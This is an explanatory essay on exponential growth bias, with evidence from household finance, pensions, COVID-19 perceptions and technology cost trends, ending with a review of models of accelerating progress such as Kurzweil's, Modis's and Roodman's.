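This explanation competes with Darwin's, which was that the mind cannot add up many slight variations over an immense time. The students who shaded every moth slightly darker readily accepted that small steps add up, but they misunderstood what causes the change. The misconception is therefore a better explanation of why people misunderstand evolution than of why some reject it. A lesson on compound growth or the age of the Earth could also succeed completely without correcting this misconception.

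### Which of these matter over ten or twenty years

Difficulty grasping geological time can't explain why anyone misjudges the next twenty years, because most adults remember a period that long. Misconceptions about natural selection also have no obvious bearing on twenty-year forecasts. The other difficulties could have some effect.

People can have trouble with large numbers even over fairly short periods. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1,024 in twenty years, from a million to slightly more than a billion. Someone who places a million halfway to a billion may think that a technology that has reached a million has covered half the distance, when it has covered a thousandth.

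Stock-and-flow errors matter in forecasts of a total. Suppose a factory sells 10 machines in its first year, and its annual sales rise by 10 every year. In year 10 it sells 100 and has sold 550 altogether. In year 20 it sells 200, twice as many, but the total has grown almost fourfold, to 2,100. A forecaster who expected the total to double as annual sales did would predict 1,100. Even if sales then fell, the number of machines in use would keep rising until more wore out each year than the factory sold. This error would not affect a forecast of the machines' price or performance.

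It is less certain that a shifting sense of normality affects technology forecasts, since Moore and colleagues studied only the weather. If it does, someone who takes the level five years earlier as normal would always see a quantity that grows by 40% a year as about 5.4 times normal, even after twenty years had multiplied it by more than 800. Old price lists and test results would correct this, so the effect is more likely to mislead people who rely on memory than people who work from records.

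Records of yes-or-no milestones, such as whether a machine has beaten a human champion, can also mislead. By analogy with the lake, they may make a steady improvement look like a sudden jump. A forecaster may see no progress before the milestone and predict too little, or, just after it, mistake the jump for a faster rate of progress and predict too much.

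## Savings, debt and epidemics: the error outside the laboratory

People who underestimate compound interest tend to borrow more and save less than people who judge it correctly. This fits the laboratory results, but a low income, impatience or weak arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Researchers can learn more by correcting the error and then observing what people do, but there are only a few such experiments.

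### A room of furniture on credit

In 1983 a national survey asked American households to imagine buying a room of furniture with a list price of 1,000 dollars and paying for it in 12 monthly instalments. Each household estimated the total it would pay, and then the interest rate that total implied. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, Stango and Zinman measured each household's bias by how far its estimated rate fell below the rate its estimated total actually implied.

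The most common estimate of the total repayment on a 1,000-dollar loan was 1,200 dollars. The extra 200 dollars looks like 20% interest, but the borrower repays 100 dollars every month for a year and owes the full 1,000 only at the start, so the true annual rate is 35%. The most common rate people gave was 18%. Fewer than 1% gave a rate that matched their own total, and almost all the others gave one that was too low. Three quarters gave a rate below even the extra repayment divided by the loan, which is 20% in this example.

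Households with larger errors were more likely to carry a credit card balance and to have borrowed for a recent purchase instead of paying cash, and less likely to have saved in the past year. These links remained when Stango and Zinman allowed for income, wealth and other household characteristics. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), they again found that more biased households borrow more and save less.

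The furniture question is a poor test of compounding, though. Someone who ignored compounding but remembered that the debt shrinks every month would divide the 200 dollars of interest by an average debt of about 540 dollars and answer 37%, which is slightly too high. People who answered 20% or less may have forgotten that the debt shrinks, a mistake closer to the bathtub errors than to exponential growth bias. Stango and Zinman show that exponential growth bias could also produce such answers, but we can't tell from the answers alone which mistake people made.

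The measure may also reflect people's experience of debt. Stated interest rates hardly differed between households, so those counted as most biased are mainly the ones that expected to pay the most for the furniture. Someone who had only seen expensive credit might expect to pay 1,800 dollars and still give 18% as the interest rate, because credit cards charged about that much.

Better evidence that the bias costs people money comes from a law that made American lenders disclose the annual rate. Where the authorities enforced the law, the most and least biased households paid more similar rates. Stango and Zinman found this even when they compared loans the same household had taken from different lenders. A household's income and patience are much the same for all its loans, so they cannot easily explain the result.

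### Compound interest and retirement savings

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, tested compounding more directly. They asked 569 American adults ten questions, such as how much 100 dollars would become after growing by 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is 673 dollars, while simple interest would give 300. Participants had a week to answer, earned more for accurate answers, and could use a calculator or ask a friend.

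Levy and Tasoff scored each person's accuracy from 0 (simple interest) to 1 (correct compounding). A third of the participants scored 0, only 4% scored 1, and the median was 0.60. About three quarters could add a single period's interest at 4%, so most people's difficulty was with compounding.

This survey suggests that most people don't correct the bias in ordinary life, since only 6% said they had used an online calculator. If most people did correct it, experiments that forbid calculators might exaggerate the bias. The median score among those who had used one was 0.96. Showing people a graph of how 100 dollars would grow made no difference.

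Pensions consist of many payments, like the savings plans that most of the German business students got wrong. McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019), in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, asked 77 members of the public in Dublin how much they would have if they put 1,000 euros a year into a fund that grew by 5% a year. After 40 years the fund would hold 126,840 euros. The median answer was about 43,000, only about 3,000 more than the total paid in.

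McGowan and colleagues also asked a similar question about 30 years of saving to 39 people at a conference on economics and psychology. Nearly all were academic researchers, and they had 30 seconds to answer. Their median answer was 75,000 euros, close to the correct 69,761. But many individual answers were far off, with the middle half ranging from 57% to 172% of the correct figure.

Levy and Tasoff had data on the investments of 296 of their participants. People who compounded correctly had 55% to 90% more invested than people who ignored compounding, depending on how the sample was weighted. These estimates allow for income, age, education, sex, household size and state. They are very uncertain because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval around the lower one runs from about 9% to 120%. The comparison also did not allow for patience, and people who care little about the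 future have less reason to save or to learn how interest works.

Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,315 American adults for *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, and accounted for patience and several other confounders. Participants chose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later, which measured both general patience and present bias, an extra preference for money available now. They also answered three questions on financial literacy and five on reasoning. The table gives the estimated difference in retirement savings at age 65 between someone who compounds correctly and someone who adds simple interest.

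| Characteristics held constant | Difference in savings |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, family, race, state, attitude to risk, patience and present bias | 77,000 dollars |
| The same, plus income, education and retirement status | 48,000 dollars |
| The same, plus financial literacy and reasoning | 40,000 dollars |

The extra controls remove almost half of the difference, and controlling for unmeasured characteristics might remove more. Even with the extra controls, an increase in bias of one standard deviation is still associated with 20,000 dollars less in retirement savings, or about 11%. Someone could make up that amount by saving an extra 13 dollars a month for forty years at 5%.

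The result is also somewhat fragile. When Goda and colleagues measured differences in savings as proportions instead of in dollars, the link was no longer statistically significant in the sample weighted to represent the country. They found no link with net worth, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. More puzzling, they found no sign that biased people paid less into their retirement plans, which is the most obvious way for the bias to reduce savings.

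Causation may also run the other way, because saving gives people practice with compound interest. Foltice and Langer, in *Exponential Growth Bias Matters*, found that American students who already had debts were more biased, while those with experience of savings products were less biased.

### Explaining compound interest to savers

An experiment that changes how well people understand interest avoids most of these problems. In *Financial illiteracy and pension contributions*, a study of more than 1,000 households in rural China, Song (2020) explained compound interest to a randomly chosen group, which raised their pension contributions by roughly 40%. The effect was larger among people who had underestimated compound interest than among those who had overestimated it. This difference suggests that the lesson did more than remind people of their pensions, since a reminder should work about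 equally well on both groups. The experiment is the strongest evidence that the error itself affects what people do with their money, even though the lesson only partly corrected it.

Savers may not need to understand compounding if someone else does the calculation for them. McGowan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Goda, Manchester and Sojourner in which Americans who saw a projection of their retirement income while joining a pension scheme contributed more than a control group. In McGowan and colleagues' own experiments, practice with a pension calculator reduced the error somewhat, mainly among better-educated people who had no pension yet.

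### Five days in March 2020

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, while infections in the United States were rising fast. In Study 1, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. On average, their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The guesses were too high on the first three days and too low on the last two.

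An invented outbreak that grows by 40% a day shows how both can be true.

| Day | True total | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 196 | 220 |
| 4 | 274 | 260 |
| 5 | 384 | 300 |

The true total rises by 284 and the guess by 160, which is 44% too little. But the guesses average 220, close to the true average of 219. Someone can therefore know roughly how large an outbreak is and still underestimate how fast it is growing. In Study 1, conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, but they also gave higher figures for the first three days, so they did not simply think the outbreak was smaller.

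Poor memory could produce the same pattern without any straight-line thinking, because participants were recalling the week's news rather than working from a stated growth rate. Someone who remembered only roughly how many cases there had been would give similar numbers for every day, and these would also be too high for the early days and too low for the later ones.

The direction of a forecasting error depends on where the forecaster draws the straight line. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, going from 1 to 32 in ten years. A forecaster who extends today's rate of increase in a straight line will predict too low a figure for every later date. Another forecaster may correctly expect 32 after ten years but imagine equal gains each year. She will expect 16.5 after five years, when the true figure is 5.7, and will probably conclude that progress has been disappointing. If she extends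 the same line to year 14, she will predict 44 instead of the true figure of 128. Straight-line thinking can therefore make forecasts too high for the near future and too low for the more distant future.

### Correcting the error and support for distancing

In Study 2, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine linear growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely than a control group's, and they were more supportive of social distancing (p = 0.019). But the doubling rate was itself alarming, and reading about it could have raised support even if it had not improved their sense of exponential growth.

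Study 3 was a fairer test, because everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time. One group then estimated the number 15 days ahead in a single step. The other group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. This second group's final estimates were 173% higher (about 2.7 times as large), and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). The difference presumably came from working through the steps. A further analysis linked the increase in support to the higher estimates.

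These p-values suggest that the gains in support were not due to chance, but they don't measure how large the gains were, and Lammers and colleagues report no other measure of them. They also did not observe whether anyone stayed at home more. People can favour distancing in a survey and still visit their friends, so the survey answers are weaker evidence about behaviour than Song's data on pension contributions.

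Few other studies existed to check the result against. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) set out the plan for a systematic review in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. By February 2022, their search of five databases had found only 11 qualifying studies, which differed too much in methods and outcomes to combine statistically.

Epidemics also grow much faster than most technologies. Cases that double every three days multiply by 32 in 15 days, so anyone who underestimates their growth finds out within weeks. A technology that doubles every two years takes ten years to grow as much. Its forecasters have more time to look up the records and calculate, but they wait longer to discover a mistake. Even with more time, people may not calculate. A third of Levy and Tasoff's participants ignored compounding although they had a week to answer.

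## The record of technologies: steady rates, S-curves and missed forecasts

The costs of many technologies have fallen by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades, so in this sense technology does compound. But the annual decline ranges from more than half for reading DNA to about 2% for American milk, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Forecasts that extend past cost trends have large errors in both directions, and over long periods they tend to predict slightly faster declines than actually occur.

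### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally, for the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a constant proportion each year:

$$p_t = p_0\,e^{-\mu t},$$

where $p_t$ is the cost of one unit after $t$ years and $\mu$ is the rate of decline.

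Wright's law, which comes from a study of aircraft costs that Theodore Wright published in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant proportion with each doubling of cumulative production, the number of units ever made. If $x$ is cumulative production and $p$ is cost, then $p = b\,x^{-w}$, where $b$ and $w$ are constants, and each doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, which makes $w$ about 0.32.

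The two laws suggest different causes. In Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, whatever anyone does. People often read Wright's law as learning by doing, so that buying more panels makes panels cheaper. But if cumulative production grows exponentially, as $x_t = x_0 e^{gt}$, Wright's law becomes

$$p_t = b\,x_0^{-w}\,e^{-wgt},$$

which is Moore's law with $\mu = wg$. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year under either law. They would disagree only if production changed pace. If it began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would predict a fall of 14% a year and Moore's law would still predict 7%.

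### Testing the laws on the past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used a method called hindcasting, in which they fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the costs in later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

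Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual instead of cumulative production did worse over short periods. Another, combining Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

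The laws performed so similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The data therefore can't show whether extra production causes costs to fall, which a government would want to know before subsidising solar panels.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began with 66 technologies and tested whether the cost of each had fallen. For 13 of them, the evidence of a fall was not statistically significant. The table shows five of the others, followed by two of the 13.

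| Technology | Years of data | Change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | – |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | – |

Farmer and Lafond used only the 53 improving technologies in their hindcasts, which makes technological progress look more reliable than it is. Failed products are also missing, because nobody makes them for long enough to leave a record of their costs.

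They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each of which extended the average change of the previous five years. Costs behaved roughly like a random walk with a trend. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by its usual amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The typical error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of a typical yearly shock and $m$ is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend itself, and over long periods it dominates. With five years of past changes, the typical error at 20 years is nine times the error at one year. The actual errors were about 1.4 times as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond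 adjusted for that.

For forecasts of up to 11 years they found no significant bias in either direction. Over longer periods, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, though fewer technologies had long enough records to test this. So technologies don't generally improve faster than their trends. People could still underestimate progress, but only if they expect less than the trend.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how wide the range of error is. In 2013 panels cost 0.82 dollars per watt, the trend was a fall of 0.10 a year in the natural logarithm of the price, and $\sigma$ was 0.15. Ten years later, the trend gives

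$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 10} \approx 0.30 \text{ dollars}.$$

With 33 past changes, the typical error in the logarithm is $0.15\sqrt{10 + 100/33} \approx 0.54$, and allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to 0.73. An error twice that size multiplies or divides the price by about 4.3, so the 95% range for 2023 runs from 0.07 to 1.29 dollars. Even after three decades of falling prices, the method gives a chance of about 8% that panels would cost more in 2023 than in 2013. For 2030 the chance is about 5%, because the expected fall in the logarithm of the price grows faster than the typical error.

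### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The best-known forecasts that underestimated a technology's growth are the International Energy Agency's projections of solar power. The agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes them in its annual World Energy Outlook. In *Creating Agent-Based Energy Transition Management Models That Can Uncover Profitable Pathways*, Hoekstra, Steinbuch and Verbong (2017) compared the outlooks from 2002 to 2016 with the capacity actually added each year. Each outlook started from a higher level than the last, because more panels had been installed in the meantime, but projected that annual additions would stay roughly flat. With flat additions, total capacity grows by the same amount each year instead of compounding.

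In 2017, for example, the agency's main scenario had total solar capacity rising in a straight line from 228 gigawatts (GW) in 2015 to 1,800 GW in 2050. That required adding about 45 GW a year, when factories could already make more than 75 GW of panels annually. The same scenario had large solar plants costing one dollar per watt in 2030, which American plants had already reached in 2017. By the end of 2025 total capacity was about 2,800 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). Subtracting recent additions suggests that the world passed 1,800 GW during 2024, which was 26 years earlier than in the scenario.

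Trend extrapolation would have missed too. Hoekstra and colleagues gave solar's average growth over the previous 26 years as 43.3% a year.

| Starting from 228 GW in 2015 | Capacity in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The agency's straight line | 677 GW |
| What happened | about 2,800 GW |
| Growth of 43.3% a year | about 8,300 GW |

The agency's figure was too low by a factor of four, and the exponential one is too high by a factor of three. Capacity did compound, but at an average of about 28% a year. Farmer and Lafond had made a similar extrapolation in an appendix, where solar reached 20% of world energy consumption by 2027. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports that solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025. That is perhaps 3% of all energy. Farmer and Lafond did warn that production seems to stray from exponential growth more than cost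 does.

The agency presents its projections as scenarios, not forecasts. They work out what would follow from stated policies. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the main scenario, then called the New Policies Scenario, assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. If governments then did more, that did not make the scenario wrong, because it was not a prediction of what they would do.

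This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain the flat line. Koomey asks why sales that had grown exponentially under existing policies should stop growing at once if those policies continued. Cheaper panels should also have raised sales. The scenario's growth from 228 to 1,800 GW is about three doublings, which would roughly halve the price of panels if it fell 20% with each doubling.

The agency's short-term forecasts, which are meant as predictions, were also too low. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reported that the agency had raised its forecast for the growth of wind and solar by 25% in six months. Weak policy assumptions also can't easily explain the low solar figures in the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050. Annual solar additions in that scenario peak at 657 GW in 2040, but the world added 605 GW in 2025. The 2040 figure comes from a pv magazine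 column by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland about their review of every outlook from 1993 to 2022. They found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate and those of solar power far too low.

The solar record is strong evidence that expert forecasts can greatly underestimate growth, but only weak evidence that exponential growth bias is the reason. The agency's forecasts followed a straight line where actual growth was exponential, as that bias would predict, but its staff used a computer model and had the past figures in front of them. Hoekstra and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including prices set too high in the model, sponsors' demands and a preference for the status quo. Koomey suspects that the model has a built-in limit on how much solar and wind power the grid can take. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell which explanation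 is right.

In its latest forecast, the agency again expects annual solar additions to stay flat. The world would add about 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That is 600 GW a year, almost exactly the 2025 figure. If additions instead kept growing at their 2025 rate of 12% a year, the total would be about 5,500 GW.

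This time there are some signs of a slowdown. pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports that China installed 61% of the 2025 total and that the United States installed 13.8% less than the year before. PV Tech adds that Chinese developers rushed to finish projects before a less generous payment system began mid-year, and that installations slowed afterwards. The agency's record is a reason to distrust another flat forecast, but this one isn't necessarily too low.

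### The airspeed record

Aircraft speeds had the opposite history. The official record rose for 70 years, through several kinds of engine, and has not moved since 1976.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed in km/h | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | piston | 41 | – |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | piston | 204 | 26% |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston | 755 | 5% |
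| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | jet | 1,822 | 5% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | jet | 3,332 | 7% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | jet | 3,530 | 0.5% |

Between 1913 and 1965 the air speed record grew by an average of 5.5% a year, doubling about every 13 years. A forecaster in 1965 could look back on half a century of fairly steady growth, with the most recent growth slightly faster than average. Extending the average rate to 2026 gives a record of nearly 90,000 km/h, about three times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

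The steady growth hid the limits of each engine type. Piston-engined aircraft have hardly become faster since 1939. One reached 855 km/h in 2017, only 13% faster than the Messerschmitt 78 years earlier. The overall record kept rising because jets took over. *The real cost of sequencing* similarly describes Moore's law for computer chips as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each innovation. It also notes that chip makers used Moore's law to plan their research, so the trend was partly a target. Meeting it took increasing research effort, and the cost of building a chip factory doubled about every four years.

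The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says the airspeed record stopped rising because of the limits of the ramjet, a jet engine without a compressor, and a lack of will to pay for anything better. The second reason is probably more important, because faster flight was possible but few customers needed it. A piloted rocket plane, the X-15, had already flown at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed craft with an air-breathing engine reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Neither counts towards this record, which is for piloted aircraft with air-breathing engines. Even Concorde, the fastest airliner in regular service, flew at little more than half the speed of the SR-71.

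### Why early data do not show the ceiling

Astral Codex Ten sets solar power against airspeed to argue that exponential growth always ends, but not necessarily when a forecaster happens to be looking at it. The formula for the logistic curve shows why the early part of the record gives so little warning. If $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the early growth rate and $h$ is the date when the quantity reaches half of its ceiling, then

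$$N = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-h)}}.$$

Long before $h$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential $E = Ke^{r(t-h)}$. Writing the logistic curve in terms of $E$ gives $N = KE/(K+E)$. It follows that $N/K = E/(K+E)$, and therefore

$$\frac{N}{E} = \frac{K}{K+E} = 1 - \frac{N}{K}.$$

The logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10% of the ceiling the gap is 10%. That is smaller than a typical yearly shock to the price of solar panels, so it would be easy to miss in data that noisy. In practice the gap is even harder to see, because a forecaster who doesn't know the true exponential will fit one to the same data, and a slightly lower fitted growth rate makes the gap look smaller.

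The error then grows quickly. The curve takes just over three of its early doubling times to rise from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, and by then the exponential is twice the true value. After about three more, the curve reaches 90% and the exponential is ten times the true value.

It is also hard to tell a low ceiling from a high one using early data. Suppose that two quantities start out on the same exponential, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. At the point where they would have reached 50 without a ceiling, the first is at 47.6 and the second at 49.8, a difference of less than 5%.

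When forecasters know nothing about the process behind a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In one version of the rule, a trend that has lasted $T$ years has a chance of $T/(T+x)$ of lasting at least $x$ more, so the chance of lasting another $T$ years is one half. Someone who applied this to the airspeed record every year from 1906 would have expected too little further growth for the first 35 years and too much for the next 35. The rule is right about half the time, but a forecaster using it can't know whether a trend is in its first or second half.

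A visible slowdown gives more information about the ceiling, though not always enough. Solar capacity grew by about 28% in 2025, compared with the earlier average of 43.3%. If the whole difference came from a logistic curve approaching its ceiling, the ceiling would be roughly 8,000 GW. But Lopez, Keiner and Breyer cite research at their university in which a world run entirely on renewable energy has 63,400 GW of solar panels. Growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to a ceiling, such as a change in Chinese payments, and a new technology can raise the ceiling. A forecaster in 1939 who expected the airspeed record to level off would have been right about piston engines, but the first jet aircraft flew that August.

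## Models of accelerating progress and the argument from faulty intuition

After piston engines reached their limit, jets kept the airspeed record rising for almost four more decades. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that throughout technology, a new method takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, so progress continues and even speeds up. In his view, people underestimate this progress because they expect a constant rate. Economic models suggest that progress speeds itself up only if each advance makes the next one easy enough. Most measured technologies don't meet this condition, and researchers disagree about how close AI research is to meeting it.

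### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil wrote that most long-range forecasts greatly underestimate future technology because forecasters take an "intuitive linear" view. They remember recent years best, and over a few years an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume progress will continue at its present pace. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 computers to 80,000 in two years, and the public hardly noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and seemed to have appeared suddenly.

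He claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. A century of progress at the 2001 rate would then take 25 years, and the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years' worth. These figures seem to apply the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, so that the first decade counts as 20 years, the second as 40 and half of the third as another 40. If the rate doubles smoothly, a century of progress takes 30 years and the 21st century brings roughly 14,800 years' worth. A bigger problem is that "years of progress" have no unit, so nobody can check either figure.

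Computing power is easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by their speed per thousand dollars and found that this figure doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the 1960s and every year by 2001. The points curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale. He called this double exponential growth, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Integrated circuits, which Moore's law describes, were the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Progress within each technology followed an S-curve, but progress across the whole series kept accelerating.

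His explanation is a short model. Let $W$ be the knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to $W$, and engineers with better computers learn faster, so $dW/dt = kW$, which gives ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil added spending on computers that grows exponentially at a rate $s$:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k\,e^{st}\,W.$$

The essay solves this equation incorrectly, but the correct solution is a double exponential, as he said. Better tools alone give a constant growth rate, so all of the acceleration comes from the growth in spending on computers. That spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.

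The model forecast that in 2023 a thousand dollars would buy $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about 1,600 dollars in late 2022, can do about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ calculations per second at the low precision that suits neural networks. Per thousand dollars, that is about a twenty-fifth of the forecast. Computing power kept growing exponentially, but not at the ever-rising rate he predicted.

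### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also treated biological evolution and technology as one accelerating process. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. The first steps in technology took tens of thousands of years, and comparable steps now take a few years. Kurzweil argues in *What's Your Law?* (2004) that the process accelerates because each epoch builds on the products of the one before. Evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create more technology.

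The physicist Theodore Modis accepted that the milestones had come faster and faster but doubted that this would continue. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, mention that he fitted a logistic curve, or S-curve, to 28 historical milestones. His analysis, published in 2002, used 13 lists of turning points since the Big Bang. He also tried an exponential but preferred the S-curve, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked. The fit also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, which suggests that his method, too, was being pushed beyond what it could support. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that growth in nature always follows an S-curve.

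The choice of milestones is a problem for both men. Suppose a historian lists events from 10 billion years ago, 5 billion, 2.5 billion and so on, always halving the time to the present. After 30 halvings the list reaches an event nine years ago, and the gaps between events seem to shrink towards zero as the list nears today. A historian who knows more about recent times would produce much the same list even if important events had always happened at a steady pace. A historian choosing events this way in 1900 would have made history appear to converge on 1900.

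Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting together 15 lists of events by different people, which all showed the same acceleration. This answers the charge that he picked the events himself, but it can't remove a bias that all the lists share. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* makes a similar complaint about his choice of technologies, since airspeed and the cost of nuclear power would not have fit the pattern.

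His answer to the S-curve objection was that a new method always replaces the old one. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes this as "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last. His answer fits the history of computing, but it assumes that the next method will arrive on time, and aircraft speed shows that it may not. Fisher and Severini also describe a forerunner, the historian Henry Adams, who proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 after studying how quickly coal extraction doubled. Adams later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

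Jin and colleagues modelled the history of AI as several S-curves added together. They fitted the curves to the cumulative number of famous AI systems since 1950 and concluded that the present wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040. However, a count of famous systems doesn't measure how good they are. The forecast also applies only if no fundamental innovation appears, and Kurzweil argues that one will.

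### One equation with three outcomes

These arguments become easier to compare with a simple growth equation. If $A$ is the level of a technology, and $c$ and $p$ are constants, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^p.$$

The exponent $p$ measures how much the level already reached helps further progress. Dividing the absolute growth rate by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate, $cA^{p-1}$. If $p$ is below 1, this proportional rate falls as the technology improves. If $p$ is 1, it stays constant and growth is exponential. If $p$ is above 1, it rises and growth is hyperbolic.

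Take a technology that starts at $A = 1$ with $c = 0.02$, so that it improves by 2% a year at first. For $p = 1$ the solution is $A = e^{0.02t}$. For $p = 1.5$ it is

$$A = \frac{1}{(1 - 0.01t)^2},$$

which reaches infinity in year 100. For $p = 0.5$ it is $(1 + 0.01t)^2$.

| Year | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
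| 99 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After ten years, nobody could use ordinary data to tell the three apart. The explosion comes in year $1/(c(p-1))$, so lowering $p$ from 1.5 to 1.1 delays it from year 100 to year 500. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post about AI forecasts, also warns that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

### Whether evolution accelerates

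Evolution shows that small, slow changes can build something as complicated as an eye over a vast period if each improvement persists. This holds even if the rate of change never rises.

The measurements show little sign that the rate rises. Most species spend most of their existence in stasis, and the fitness gains of Lenski's bacteria shrink over time. His power law solves the growth equation. If fitness rises as time to the power $b$, then $p = 1 - 1/b$, and his $b$ of 0.095 gives a $p$ of about −9.5, far below the 1 needed for exponential growth.

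A single experiment on bacteria doesn't represent all of evolution. Kurzweil suggests that DNA allowed faster evolutionary experiments and that the Cambrian body plans sped up what followed. Evolution may well have accelerated in some lineages for these reasons, but his list follows only the lineage that led to humans and computers. Other lineages have had just as long to speed up, and many are still bacteria. Even if the human lineage did accelerate, technological progress over the next twenty years depends on engineers and budgets, which grow at their own rates.

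### Twelve thousand years of output and fifty years of chips

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman tested for hyperbolic growth by fitting a version of the growth equation with random shocks to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. The fitted model's median path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output. He also found that using up a natural resource could turn the model's explosive growth into a collapse.

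The usual explanation for $p$ above 1 is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas can feed more people. This feedback weakened when richer people began to have fewer children, which is also why von Foerster's population curve failed. The simplest hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047 would grow by almost 5% a year in 2026. The world economy grew about that fast in the 1960s, but its growth has since slowed to around 3%.

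In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected that the estimates for ancient times are largely guesswork. The record could also consist of a few long periods of fairly steady growth, separated by the arrival of farming and industry. A model with separate periods gives no date for a growth explosion, because it doesn't predict when the next period will start.

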